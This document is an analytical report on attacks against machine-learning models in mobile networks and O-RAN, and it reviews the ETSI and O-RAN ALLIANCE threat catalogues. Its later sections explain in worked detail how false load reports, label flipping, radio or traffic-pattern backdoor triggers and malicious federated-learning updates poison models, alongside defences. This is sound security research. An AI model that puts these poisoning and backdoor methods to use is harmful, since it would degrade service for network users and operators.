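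Habler and colleagues assume that a phone has more access. In their threat model, it has query access to the model's decisions because it can tell which cell serves it. To demonstrate an attack with this access, they used HopSkipJump, a method that searches for a model's decision boundary between two known inputs. They attacked a classifier in the O-RAN reference software. The classifier rates a phone's signal as poor, average, good or excellent. The attack produced a signal that the classifier rated poor although it was excellent by experts' thresholds.

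This is weak evidence that a phone could do the same. Habler and colleagues worked offline with a fixed dataset because the software release was incomplete. They began with two samples from the training set, which a customer would not have, and attacked the classifier directly. A real phone would see only which cell serves it, and that choice also depends on predictions about the neighbouring cells and on the operator's policy. The attack would also be slow. At one handover decision a minute, 1,000 queries would take nearly 17 hours, and the load on the cells would change in the meantime. Atli's "cannot query" is slightly too strong, since the phone does get an occasional and ambiguous answer, but it is more accurate than assuming ordinary query access.

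### The myopic attacker

*Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) had already built an attacker model around such limits. Its "myopic" attacker owns one or more devices with valid subscriptions and has no other access. The attacker can use research papers and technical reports to guess some of the features that a model uses, but can't see the model, its training data or its output, and can't alter any data once the network has collected it. The attacker can therefore only guess a change and try it.

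The myopic attacker can't alter the model's input directly. They have to make a change $\epsilon$ to the raw data $x$, before the network computes the features $F_x$ that the model $M$ receives:

$$M(F_{x+\epsilon})\neq M(F_x)$$

The attack succeeds if altering the data changes the model's output. The attacker doesn't fully control which features change. Adding bytes to a phone's packets, for example, also alters the recorded duration of the connection. The attacker also can't easily check the result, because a network function combines the model's output with other inputs before there is any effect a phone could detect.

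An attacker might accept such poor odds because trying takes little effort. Falsifying reports may require bypassing a phone's security mechanisms, but only once for each brand. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that the damage could be financial as well as technical, since operators may owe penalties when they miss the quality of service promised in their contracts.

Researchers had no access to operators' AI equipment, so Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt six prototypes from the literature using public datasets, two real and four synthetic. They altered only raw values that a device owner could influence, updated everything that depended on those values, and stayed within the protocol's limits. This avoids the infeasible inputs that image-based methods tend to produce on network data.

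| Task of the model | What the attacker altered | Effect on the running model |
|---|---|---|
| Separating active from background traffic, for slicing | Size of packets from six devices | Strong for three devices, slight for three |
| Predicting channel quality from other measurements | Reported signal power, or packet and byte counts | Clear loss of accuracy from false power values, none from packets or bytes alone |
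| Predicting channel quality from the last 30 reports | One report a minute | Errors built up, most of all when the false value was zero |
| Recognising a signal's modulation | 25 to 100 of 256 signal measurements | Strong random changes defeated both models tested |
| Dividing transmission power among 20 phones | One phone's reported position | Other phones in the cell lost 3 to 20 percent of their spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of spectrum) |
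| Choosing a slice from network indicators | Day and hour | None |

Apruzzese and colleagues also tested attacks on the traffic model during training. The six devices made up about 5 percent of the hosts, and the network retrained the model on traffic from all hosts. Replacing a quarter of the six devices' flows with altered ones did not affect the network as a whole, but damage began when they replaced half, which would be about 2.5 percent of the training data. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make models less sensitive to small changes, did not help at either stage.

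The two stages overlap in the third model in the table because it updates itself after every report. A false value first distorts the next predictions and then becomes training data. Ten false reports in ten minutes were enough to produce a lasting error.

Five of the six systems got worse, but the results are not equally convincing. Strong random changes to a radio signal are hard to distinguish from ordinary jamming. In the power allocation case, the model gave the correct answer for the position it received, but that position was false. A conventional algorithm would presumably have made the same mistake. The effect was still large compared with that of an earlier black-box attack on the same model, which could move all 20 phones and reduced spectral efficiency by up to 20 percent. However, the earlier attack moved phones by only centimetres, so the comparison makes the myopic attacker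 look stronger than it is.

The failures are more useful to a designer. In the last case, the attacker could influence only the time of day, and the features that mattered came from inside the network. The second model recovered fully, with almost no loss of accuracy, when the defenders removed the features under attack, but they had to know in advance which features those were. This defence is of limited use for a handover model, which needs measurements from phones.

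Apruzzese and colleagues tested only one model for most tasks and did not claim that every deployed model is vulnerable. Their traffic data came from a university campus in 2013. Operators they interviewed accepted that the attacks were feasible, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement. Later experiments have mostly given the attacker more access. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues put a malicious application on the controller and found its black-box attacks about as effective as white-box ones, which suggests that an attacker with that much access to the data gains little from knowing the model's internals.

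### Does Atli's argument hold in O-RAN?

In O-RAN, an outside company can have insider access, because its xApp may run on the same controller as the model it attacks and read from the same data store, the Shared Data Layer.

All of Atli's limits then weaken. The application may be unable to choose the model's inputs, but it can observe real inputs and the model's decisions, which Kumar calls passive query access. Gajjar and colleagues used this access to train a copy of the model from only the inputs and final decisions, without scores. An application that can write to the store also bypasses the radio protocol. The malicious xApp in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) replaces letters in the names of recorded messages with lookalikes from other alphabets. A phone could not do this over the air, because the protocol sends message types as codes rather than text.

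How realistic this is depends on the xApp's permissions. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* assumes that the xApp can read and write to the databases, and cites an O-RAN ALLIANCE study that noted a lack of robust authentication and authorisation for them. Gajjar and colleagues describe stricter rules in the alliance's security requirements. Under these rules, an application needs a certificate signed by the operator, the controller must authenticate the application before it uses the databases, and the application's role determines which data it may use.

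Those rules leave gaps. A signature shows who supplied the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. Most controllers also don't monitor how an application behaves after admission. An operator may grant write access when read access would be enough. Gajjar and colleagues point to several telecom breaches that involved or may have involved poor access controls, though none was an attack on an xApp. Even a correct read-only role prevents only the tampering. The application can still copy the model, and an accomplice with a phone could then use the copy to work out which false reports to send.

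The accomplice may not need an application, because the near-real-time RIC supplies analytics to authorised outside subscribers over an interface called Y1. Subscribers could use these analytics to train a copy. Gajjar and colleagues also describe an experiment in which such a subscriber passed the analytics to a jammer. The jammer did nearly as much harm as constant jamming while using much less energy and transmitting for much less time.

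Even inside the controller, an attacker is still limited by time. An xApp's cycle is so short that the attacker has at most a second to change the data, and has to keep changing it. An rApp's inputs may stay in place for minutes or hours, so the non-real-time RIC is easier to tamper with.

Atli's argument therefore holds for a phone outside a closed base station. It also holds for a phone in O-RAN, but many more companies have inside access there.

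### Which attacks become harder, and which easier

The comparison here is with a public prediction service that returns scores.

| Class | Phone owner, closed base station | Third-party application, O-RAN |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Harder, mostly guesswork | Easier with write access, harder without it |
| Data poisoning | Possible where the model retrains on phone data, but diluted | Easier if the shared data also feeds retraining |
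| Model poisoning | Out of reach | Out of reach, unless the application trains or hosts the model |
| Model extraction | Much harder | Feasible with read access alone |
| Membership inference | Much harder | Possible if the application sees scores |

If the operator retrains on a phone's reports, the phone can influence both the training data and the live inputs. An attacker could then use the same kind of message to send the poisoned examples that create a backdoor and, later, the trigger that activates it. Kumar considers this much more difficult from outside than from inside. One phone supplies a tiny share of the data, and its owner can't see whether the backdoor took hold. Still, a review that sorted attackers only into insiders and outsiders could miss that an outsider has this access.

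Membership inference deserves more attention in O-RAN than Kumar's reasoning about closed base stations would suggest. The developer of an xApp may see a model's outputs but not its training data, and so has a reason to try to infer what the data contains, unlike an employee who can already open it.

The core network falls somewhere between the two columns. Ericsson notes that each function in a 5G core exposes standardised, open interfaces to the others. The NWDAF answers requests for analytics, so a compromised core function with the right permissions could request predictions repeatedly, much like a customer of a public service, but could not choose the data behind them. This access suits extraction and other privacy attacks better than evasion.

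## How have ETSI and the O-RAN ALLIANCE adapted the general classes?

Two standards documents connect the general classes of attack to the parts of a mobile network. ETSI's telecom report starts from the jobs operators give AI, such as diagnosing faults or improving handovers, and discusses how someone could attack each one. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) starts from the assets in an O-RAN network, such as databases and controller software, and catalogues the threats to them. Neither contains binding requirements.

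### ETSI's arrangement by use

ETSI takes five classes of attack from NIST: supply chain, evasion, poisoning, privacy and prompt injection. It also takes four attacker goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and abuse. ETSI published its telecom report in June 2025 but kept NIST's older term "abuse" for misuse, perhaps because the last entry in the report's change history dates from January 2024.

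The shortened definition of the privacy class covers only the extraction of sensitive information from the training data, whereas the privacy goal also includes discovering the model's characteristics. An attack that copies a model by querying it therefore has one of the four goals but fits none of the five classes.

ETSI also assigns each use of AI to a phase of the network's life. Day 0 is planning, Day 1 is deployment, and Day 2 runs from the start of normal operation until the operator shuts the network down. The phases come from the practice of bringing new network software into service. They don't help much in classifying attacks on AI, because almost every use falls on Day 2. The exception is automated network design, in which a language model might turn business goals into technical requirements on Day 0 and write configuration files on Day 1. The phases also follow the network's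 life rather than the model's. An operator may retrain a handover model many times during Day 2, so poisoning and evasion of that model both fall on Day 2.

One use that ETSI discusses is anomaly detection, where the NWDAF looks for phones that someone has hijacked or misused. Signs include an unexpected location, repeated switching between neighbouring cells and traffic that suggests a flooding attack. ETSI describes two ways to defeat such a detector. An attacker could make small, smooth changes to a signal over time so that abnormal behaviour looks normal, or could add malicious behaviour labelled as harmless to the training data. This is one of the more realistic cases for an outsider, since someone who controls hijacked phones also controls much of the behaviour that the model classifies.

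Other attacks do harm by misleading the operator's staff. If a model attributes a fault to the wrong component, the repair team may be busy elsewhere while the attacker does something worse. An attacker could also make a model that predicts hardware failures raise false alarms for the same purpose, or keep it from warning about a disk that is about to break. NIST would class all of these as integrity violations, but ETSI's arrangement by use better shows why someone would want to cause them.

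In self-healing, a language model proposes repairs for a fault, such as manual steps, configuration changes and software patches. A poisoned model could propose a repair that fixes the visible problem but leaves a weakness for the attacker to exploit. In load balancing, ETSI describes a poisoned model that overloads particular cells when it receives a trigger, which is a backdoor.

The evidence for many of these attacks is limited. ETSI's references include only two experimental studies of attacks, one on time series in general and one on log analysis. ETSI mostly extrapolates its claims about handovers, load balancing and customer forecasts from the fact that the models for these tasks also process time series. It attributes a poisoning attack on anomaly detectors to Nguyen and colleagues but doesn't list their work in its references.

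ETSI also rarely specifies what access the attacker has. In one example, the attacker makes a model underestimate how many customers will leave, and the operator loses revenue. That model might use support tickets, chats, social media posts and network measurements, so the attacker would presumably have to influence the records of many customers. For a handover model, readers cannot tell without this information whether a phone could carry out the attack or only an application on the controller could.

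Some of the recommended defences don't match the attacks. For poisoned fault-diagnosis models, ETSI recommends training on adversarial examples, which mainly defends against evasion and wouldn't reliably remove a backdoor.

### The missing mapping

ETSI introduces its discussion of attacks by promising to map each use to NIST's classification of the main attack technique and the attacker's goal. It often mentions poisoning or prompt injection in the discussion, but does not assign each use a class and a goal.

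The table fills in the mapping from the attacks that ETSI describes. Some of the assignments are debatable.

| Use | Phase | Example of an attack | Closest class | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Day 2 | Abnormal behaviour looks normal | Evasion, poisoning, prompt injection | Integrity |
| Fault diagnosis | Day 2 | The model blames the wrong component | Poisoning | Integrity |
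| Predictive maintenance | Day 2 | The model misses a coming failure | Evasion, poisoning | Integrity, availability |
| Self-healing | Day 2 | A repair leaves a weakness open | Poisoning | Integrity or abuse |
| Handover optimisation | Day 2 | Phones move to poorer cells | Evasion | Integrity |
| Load balancing | Day 2 | A trigger overloads chosen cells | Poisoning | Integrity, availability |
| Network design | Days 0 and 1 | Captured prompts reveal confidential plans | Privacy | Privacy |
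| Ticket routing | Day 2 | A customer's ticket contains instructions for the model | Prompt injection | Privacy, integrity |
| Customer loss prediction | Day 2 | The forecast is too optimistic | Evasion | Integrity |
| Service assurance | Day 2 | Any attack on the models it combines | Several | Several |

Writing out the mapping reveals problems that are hard to see in the prose. The supply-chain class isn't the main class for any use, even though operators buy many of these models. The network design example fits the privacy class only loosely, because the secrets are in the prompts rather than the training data. Reviewers might also disagree about whether the attacker in the self-healing example corrupts the model's output or abuses a working model to create a weakness.

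Service assurance predicts and prevents breaches of the operator's contracts. ETSI treats the attacks on it as the union of the attacks on its component systems. However, those systems form a chain in which one model diagnoses a problem, another proposes a response, and a third may carry it out. A list of attacks on the separate models would miss an error that is harmless in the diagnosis but dangerous once the last model acts on it.

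### The O-RAN catalogue

The O-RAN ALLIANCE completed version 5.00 of its threat report in December 2024. The report covers threats to the whole architecture, including radio jamming and break-ins at equipment sites. The part on AI lists 37 threats in 12 families. Most entries have an identifier, a title, a description, a threat type, an impact and a list of affected assets.

The threat types come from STRIDE, a scheme from Microsoft whose name is made of the initials of six kinds of threat. Each violates a different security property:

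- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else, violates authenticity
- tampering violates integrity
- repudiation, or denying an action without anyone being able to prove it, violates non-repudiation
- information disclosure violates confidentiality
- denial of service violates availability
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one shouldn't have, violates authorisation

One entry outside the AI part has all six types. It concerns badly managed identifiers in the O-Cloud, the computing platform that runs O-RAN software. If two objects share an identifier, an update meant for one may overwrite the other, which is tampering. Monitoring tools may also merge their logs, so nobody can tell which object did what. An attacker who can guess identifiers may gain access to someone else's resources.

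STRIDE is less informative for AI. Of the 37 AI entries, 24 are classed as tampering, 17 as information disclosure and three as denial of service; seven entries have two types. None has any of STRIDE's other three types. STRIDE therefore distinguishes attacks that change something from attacks that reveal something, but it classes both poisoning and evasion as tampering. The three verbs in ETSI's ontology, "do", "learn" and "reveal", would at least separate those two.

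Tampering is also an awkward label for some evasion attacks, because a customer can falsify their own phone's reports without altering anything in the operator's systems. The absence of elevation of privilege is questionable too, since the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists unauthorised access as a possible result of evasion.

| Family | Entries | Example | STRIDE types in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation (IM) | 4 | Giving training data wrong labels | Tampering, information disclosure |
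| Data poisoning (DP) | 3 | Feeding in bad data from a compromised source | Tampering |
| Membership inference (MEI) | 3 | Finding out whether a person's data was in the training set | Information disclosure |
| Model stealing (ME) | 3 | Using a stolen model to prepare an evasion attack | Information disclosure, tampering |
| Model inversion (MOI) | 2 | Refining queries until they approximate the training data | Information disclosure |
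| Supply chain (SC) | 6 | Tampering with the chips that run a model | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Output integrity (OI) | 2 | Changing a model's output so that some subscribers get worse service | Tampering, denial of service |
| Model poisoning (MP) | 4 | Editing a trained model's parameter file | Tampering |
| Model skewing (MS) | 2 | Corrupting the feedback that a deployed model learns from | Tampering |
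| Transfer learning (TL) | 4 | Planting a backdoor that carries over to a model built on the first one | Tampering, information disclosure |
| Energy-latency (EL) | 3 | Working out a neural network's layers from its power use and timing | Information disclosure, denial of service |
| Evasion (EV) | 1 | Altering the input to a model on one of the RICs | Tampering |

Ten of the families correspond to the ten items in OWASP's draft list for machine learning, which the O-RAN ALLIANCE cites. The other two, energy-latency and evasion, are classes in NIST's index. Some entries also resemble NIST's work, though the O-RAN ALLIANCE doesn't list NIST's taxonomy in its references. For example, NIST describes attacker capabilities in almost the same words as the O-RAN threat titles "Training Data Control", "Testing Data Control" and "Model Control".

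Attacker capabilities are a poor basis for defining threats, because the same capability can be used in many attacks. The O-RAN entry "Label Manipulation", in which the attacker changes the labels, also appears to reverse the meaning of the corresponding NIST term, "label limit", which is a restriction on the attacker.

### One entry, field by field

The first model poisoning entry is one of the most complete. It would apply to someone who edits a handover model's parameter file.

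| Field | Content | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat ID | T-AIML-MP-01 | Lets other documents refer to this exact threat |
| Title | Model Parameter Poisoning | Names the method |
| Description | An attacker with access to a trained model's parameter file edits it to change the predictions | States the access needed, but not who has it |
| Threat type | Tampering | Gives the STRIDE category |
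| Vulnerabilities | Weak access control, poor monitoring and logging, no control against poisoning | Suggests what to fix |
| Impact type | Integrity | Names the property at stake |
| Affected assets | The trained model (ASSET-D-26), the xApps and rApps that use machine learning (ASSET-C-12), and the prediction results built into the model (ASSET-D-27) | Shows what needs protection |

The impact adds little here, because tampering violates integrity by definition. The description is more useful because it depends on access to the file rather than a stage of the life cycle. The entry therefore covers an attacker who edits the handover model on its way to the base station, an attack that had no clear place in NIST's two stages. The last entry in the same family also lists weaknesses in model transfer among the vulnerabilities.

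Many other entries are less complete. Only 11 of the 37 have a vulnerabilities field, and some of those fields contain almost no information. Three input manipulation entries list only vulnerabilities in data sources and in the training database. One of them concerns changes to live inputs, for which the training database is mostly irrelevant.

The asset field is the main link between the catalogue and a real network, but it is often too broad. Nine entries list the same six assets, although their threats range from poisoned training data to theft of a model through queries. Of the 37 entries, 25 list near-real-time RIC software as an affected asset, so a controller vendor searching for threats to its product would get most of the catalogue.

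In other places the field is too narrow. The three membership inference entries list the trained model and the RIC software but not the training data, even though the attack reveals information about training records. The model inversion entries do list the training data.

### Where the families overlap

Eight entries in five families describe tampering with training data. Suppose a vendor sells an operator a set of handover records with deliberately wrong labels, which it chose with full knowledge of the operator's training algorithm. This fits at least five entries:

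- IM-1, because the attacker modifies training samples
- IM-3, because the attacker changes labels
- DP-03, because the attacker has white-box knowledge
- SC-01, because the data came through the supply chain
- MS-01, because the resulting model is skewed

If the operator later builds another model on top of the first one, TL-01 also applies. The families overlap because each is defined by a different criterion: what the attacker controls (input manipulation), what the attacker knows (data poisoning), the route (supply chain), the result (model skewing) or where the damage eventually appears (transfer learning). The choice of family affects the risk rating, since the O-RAN ALLIANCE rates the two input manipulation entries as medium risk and the other four as high.

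The evasion family, by contrast, is too small. Its only entry is "Grey-box based Data Evasion", whereas data poisoning has separate black-box, grey-box and white-box entries. The entry's description is also confusing, because it concerns the input to an application on either RIC but then mentions the model, its parameters and its gradient. Changing the parameters is model poisoning rather than evasion.

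A phone could send false reports to a model in the distributed unit of an O-RAN base station. The evasion entry doesn't fit this attack, because the model isn't on a RIC and the attacker may know almost nothing about it. The best match is IM-2, "Testing Data Control". In NIST's vocabulary, testing data can mean the inputs that a deployed model receives, while 3GPP uses "testing" to mean a check before the model goes into use. An engineer who knew only the 3GPP meaning could easily overlook the entry.

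Evasion also appears in ME-03, in which the attacker first steals the model, and in TL-03, in which the same input fools both a source model and one built from it. TL-03 gives self-driving cars and healthcare as examples and refers to inputs that look similar to harmless ones. Its description seems to be general text about machine learning that nobody adapted to radio networks.

Model theft is also spread across several families. The three entries in the model stealing family mostly describe what a thief could do with the model, such as compete with its developer or recover personal data. Entries in other families describe the methods of theft. TL-02 describes theft through queries, and EL-01, titled "Model Extraction", describes theft through measurements of energy and timing.

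In the energy-latency family, only EL-03 matches NIST's use of the term, which refers to inputs that slow a model down or increase its energy use. The other two entries describe side-channel attacks, in which the attacker measures energy and delay to learn something about the model or its data. These attacks need different defences. A limit on computing time per request could contain the attack in EL-03 but would do little against side-channel attacks.

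### What the link to components adds

Despite these overlaps, the O-RAN catalogue has advantages over a general taxonomy. For example, its output integrity entries apply OWASP's general class to particular O-RAN components. The O-RAN ALLIANCE describes both an out-of-range value that disrupts the receiving component and a subtler change that gives some subscribers better or worse service than others. The affected assets include policies sent over the A1 interface and data from the base station, and a reviewer can check how each is protected.

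The energy-latency entries are also more specific than most, listing the firmware of hardware accelerators and the software layer that connects accelerators to applications. Without this detail, accelerator suppliers might assume that attacks on AI were not their responsibility.

ETSI and the O-RAN ALLIANCE give different information about the same attack. ETSI describes the visible effect of misleading a handover model with false signal reports, which is worse service in chosen cells. The O-RAN catalogue has no handover entry, but it identifies data and software that the attack could affect. ETSI's account would help an operator decide which models to review first. The catalogue is more useful during the review, because an engineer can record a finding against an identifier and assign an asset to the company responsible for it.

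For that kind of checklist, duplicates are less harmful than gaps. They waste time, but a reviewer is unlikely to overlook training-data tampering when it is listed five times. Duplicates do more harm when people count threats or use the identifiers to justify requirements. The total of 37 does not measure how many distinct attacks O-RAN faces, and two teams could treat the same attack differently if it has more than one identifier.

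Adding cross-references would be a simple improvement. The two model skewing entries already refer to related threats against rApps and against the service management and orchestration framework (SMO), the management system that contains the non-real-time RIC. Separate fields for route, attacker knowledge and life-cycle stage would also help, and the existing identifiers could stay the same.

### From three threats to 37, and later versions

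ETSI has also published a much shorter version of the catalogue. Its *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (TR 104 106, 2025) republishes O-RAN version 3.00 from March 2024. It came out in June 2025, the same month as ETSI's telecom report and six months after the O-RAN ALLIANCE completed version 5.00.

The older version has only three entries in its machine learning part:

- T-ML-01 covers altered training data, including bad data fed to a model that keeps learning while in use.
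- T-ML-02 combines two different attacks, changing a model's parameters and extracting confidential data from it.
- T-ML-03 covers malicious behaviour hidden in a public model that someone else then builds on.

None of these entries covers evasion. Unlike entries about the SMO in the same document, they also have no threat type, impact or list of assets. Insider poisoning of AI has its own entry in the SMO part, so there was already some overlap in 2024.

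The older version's one advantage is that it sets out three deployment scenarios, each with the components and interfaces involved. In all three, the non-real-time RIC trains the model, which then runs on the same controller, on the near-real-time RIC, or in the central or distributed unit. The AI part of version 5.00 has no such scenarios, so it is harder to work out where a given threat applies.

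The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group says that ETSI and the US standards body ATIS acknowledged the maturity of its security specifications by publishing them. However, the ETSI edition was already out of date on AI threats when it appeared. A contract that cites ETSI's TR 104 106 refers to three machine learning threats, compared with 37 for one that cites O-RAN version 5.00.

Later versions address some of the weaknesses. Version 7.00 brought the generic O-Cloud threats into line with STRIDE, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*. Version 8.00, which followed in February 2026, addresses two of the clearest gaps in version 5.00. It adds AI threats focused on evasion and adds vulnerabilities to the existing AI entries, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025*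 (2026).

Version 9.00 refines the links between selected AI threats and their assets, and changes the risk method to account for existing security requirements, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). The O-RAN ALLIANCE announced another 66 new or updated documents on its *News & Events* page in October 2026, so a further revision may already exist.

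The summaries of versions 7.00 to 9.00 do not mention merging the overlapping families. New evasion entries could add to the overlap if the older evasion entries remain under input manipulation, model stealing and transfer learning.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE also maintains a separate study of AI security with its own threat model. The alliance says that in February 2026 it aligned the study's definition of assets with the main threat report and added two threats, watermark stripping (removing a hidden mark that identifies a model or its output) and model dependency. Anyone who uses the main catalogue as a checklist should therefore compare it with the study and record the version of each.

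## How do attacks on training data and learning work in networks?

A training-time attack changes what a model learns through its data, labels, feedback or learning process. The O-RAN catalogue lists many such attacks but rarely sets out their steps. The general poisoning formula gives the attacker's aim, but not how an attacker would get false data into an operator's training set. In a mobile network, an attacker might influence training through a phone's reports, a mislabelled record, another base station's model update or a burst of radio interference.

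### False measurements

Operators can save energy by switching off cells that carry little traffic, and a model can learn from past load reports when a cell can safely be switched off. An attacker who wants to poison the model needs a source of measurements that the training system trusts. The attacker sends false values while the system is collecting data, the network stores them with the genuine reports, and the model learns from both. The harm occurs when the operator later acts on the retrained model. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes two possible sources: a botnet of compromised phones that report false metrics, and spoofed messages on the E2 interface.

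The simplest model of this kind learns only an average. Suppose a cell's load averages 60 percent over 1,000 reports, and the operator switches the cell off if the average falls below 59 percent. An attacker replaces 20 reports of 60 percent with zeros. This lowers the total by 20 × 60 = 1,200 and the average by 1.2 points to 58.8 percent, so the operator switches the cell off. Only 2 percent of the reports are false, and phone use in the area has not changed.

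Checking that every report lies in a valid range doesn't stop this attack, because zero is a legitimate load, but it does limit it. Replacing $k$ of $n$ typical reports with a value $a$ lowers a mean of $\mu$ by

$$\frac{k(\mu-a)}{n}$$

If the system accepts only values from 0 to 100, each false report can lower the mean by at most 0.06 points, so the attacker needs at least 17 to bring it below 59 percent. Without this range check, a single report of −1,140 percent would lower the mean as much as the 20 zeros. A stricter minimum of 30 percent would raise the number needed to 34, but it would throw away genuine reports from quiet nights, which matter most for this model.

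Neural networks have no such simple limit, but small shares of false data can harm them too. In a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, a myopic attacker began to damage a traffic classifier when false data made up about 2.5 percent of the training data.

One defence is to check how measurements change over time. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) puts a detector in a separate xApp, which collects reports from the base stations and flags unusual sequences before the control xApps use them. The detector would probably catch zeros scattered among busy-hour reports, but it might miss a gradual decline. The O-RAN ALLIANCE warns that slow poisoning by someone who knows the algorithm is very hard to detect.

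Another defence limits the damage from false records that get into the training data. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that a false record can corrupt only one model. With a fifth of the data poisoned, using more parts made the attacker's intended errors rarer but also lowered accuracy, because each model had less data to learn from. They settled on 15 parts, which kept accuracy above 80 percent. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, so the results are weak evidence about load reports. They also point out that researchers usually ignore the energy such defences use, which is a problem if the protected model is meant to save energy.

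### Wrong labels

Label flipping changes the labels in training data but not the measurements, so checks on the measurements' range or sequence don't detect it. For example, an attacker who relabels hostile traffic as harmless can train a detector of hijacked phones to ignore similar traffic.

An attacker can sometimes change labels without access to a database. In a handover model, for example, the label may be whether the connection held after the phone changed cells. A phone that deliberately drops its connection after good handovers would produce wrong labels through ordinary signalling, though only for its own handovers.

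*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) measured the effect of label flipping on a detector that many vehicles train together. When the attacker flipped every label at the 70 participants with the most accurate models, average accuracy fell to 53 percent, barely better than guessing. This is close to a worst case, because a real attacker might not know which participants to choose, as the paper acknowledges, and few could corrupt so many.

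Damage on that scale would be obvious in a test with correct labels. But if the operator tests the model on a held-back share of the same mislabelled data, the test would count repeated errors as correct answers. A small test set with independently checked labels is therefore more useful than a large one from the usual source.

### Backdoors with a radio or traffic trigger

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and pairs them with the attacker's chosen output. The model learns to produce that output when the trigger is present. It also learns the ordinary task, so it still passes tests on clean inputs.

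A backdoor's trigger can be a feature of a radio signal. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) attacked a model that identifies how a transmitter has encoded data onto a radio wave. A transmitter's power amplifier distorts any part of a signal above a certain strength. The simulated attacker pushed parts of some signals just over that limit, leaving a characteristic distortion, and labelled those signals with the wrong encoding.

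At a moderate noise level, poisoning 5 percent of the training signals was enough to make the model misread about 95 percent of signals containing the trigger in the way the attacker wanted. Its accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2 percent of an unpoisoned model's. Three standard defences failed to find the backdoor, probably because the trigger looks like the distortion that amplifiers normally produce.

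Salmi and Bogucka call the attack physical because the distortion happens before the signal is recorded, so the attacker need not break into the stored data. However, the attacker also changes the labels, which would still require access to the labelling or control of a transmitter whose declared settings supply the labels.

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) describes a second attack by Salmi and Bogucka, which placed the trigger in the part of the signal that most influenced the model. The attack altered about 4 percent of the samples within a signal and succeeded 69 to 80 percent of the time against one type of network. Although the triggers differ, the two papers give identical figures for two of the three defences, so the second set of defence results may not be independent evidence. Other triggers need no change to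 the input, such as the radio channel itself in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025).

For control software, the trigger can be a pattern in the network's performance measurements. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) studied xApps trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Their data came from Colosseum, a large radio network emulator. The model's input was a window of 20 time steps with eight measurements each, such as bit rate, error rate and signal strength. The backdoored model maintained service quality on clean inputs but chose an action that degraded it when the trigger appeared.

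Valid ranges offer much less protection against a backdoor than against false load reports. The false reports worked by adding up, so a limit on each report also limited their combined effect. With a backdoor, the model learns to associate a certain combination of values with a certain action, and each value can be ordinary. For example, an attacker could use three consecutive load reports of 57, 66 and 57 percent as a trigger without changing the 60 percent average. A range check would exclude triggers made of impossible values, but many possible triggers would remain.

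Uddin and colleagues tested a defence based on how the measurements vary together, which a range check can't detect. It uses clean data to find the 20 main patterns of variation among the 160 numbers in a window, then removes everything else from each new input. When the trigger lay outside those patterns, the defence restored normal performance against all four backdoor methods they tried. They then made the trigger resemble ordinary variation, with lower bit rates and more errors.

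| Backdoor method | Performance recovered by the filter | Recovered by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 0% | 100% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. This one was trained only on normal data, so it rebuilt inputs containing the trigger in a more normal form. It clearly did better than the other defence, but both need clean training data. When a tenth of the filter's training data contained the trigger, its recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9 percent to zero.

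The experiment is highly simplified, since the model could choose between only two actions, one of them harmful by definition. One method placed the trigger in half the training episodes, which a dishonest vendor could do but a phone's owner could not. The attacker also needs a way to alter live measurements later, so a vendor might need an accomplice inside the network.

### Malicious updates in federated learning

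When base stations train a model by federated learning, the server starts each round by distributing the current global model. Every station trains it further on local data and returns only the new parameters. If all stations count equally, the server takes a plain average:

$$\theta_G^{t+1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\theta_n^{t+1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of stations, $\theta_n^{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that station $n$ returns, and $\theta_G^{t+1}$ is the new global model.

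A compromised station can return any numbers, and averaging does not limit their influence. An attacker who can guess roughly what the other stations will send can produce any average they want. For example, if 19 honest stations return 1 for a parameter, an attacker controlling a twentieth station can make the average 5 by sending 81, because (19 + 81)/20 = 5.

Clipping addresses this by having the server measure how much each station has changed the model and shrink any change above a limit $C$. If the parameter started the round at 1 and the limit is 0.5, the server treats the 81 as 1.5 and the average becomes 1.025. One station can then shift the model by at most $C/N$ per round. But small shifts in the same direction can add up over many rounds, and several stations can act together. Clipping also doesn't stop harmful changes within the limit, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

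Robust averaging replaces the mean with something less sensitive to extremes. The server can take the median of each parameter, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values first. Krum keeps only the update closest to the rest. All three would exclude the 81, but they are weaker against groups of attackers who send similar updates and against any attacker whose updates stay close to those of the honest stations.

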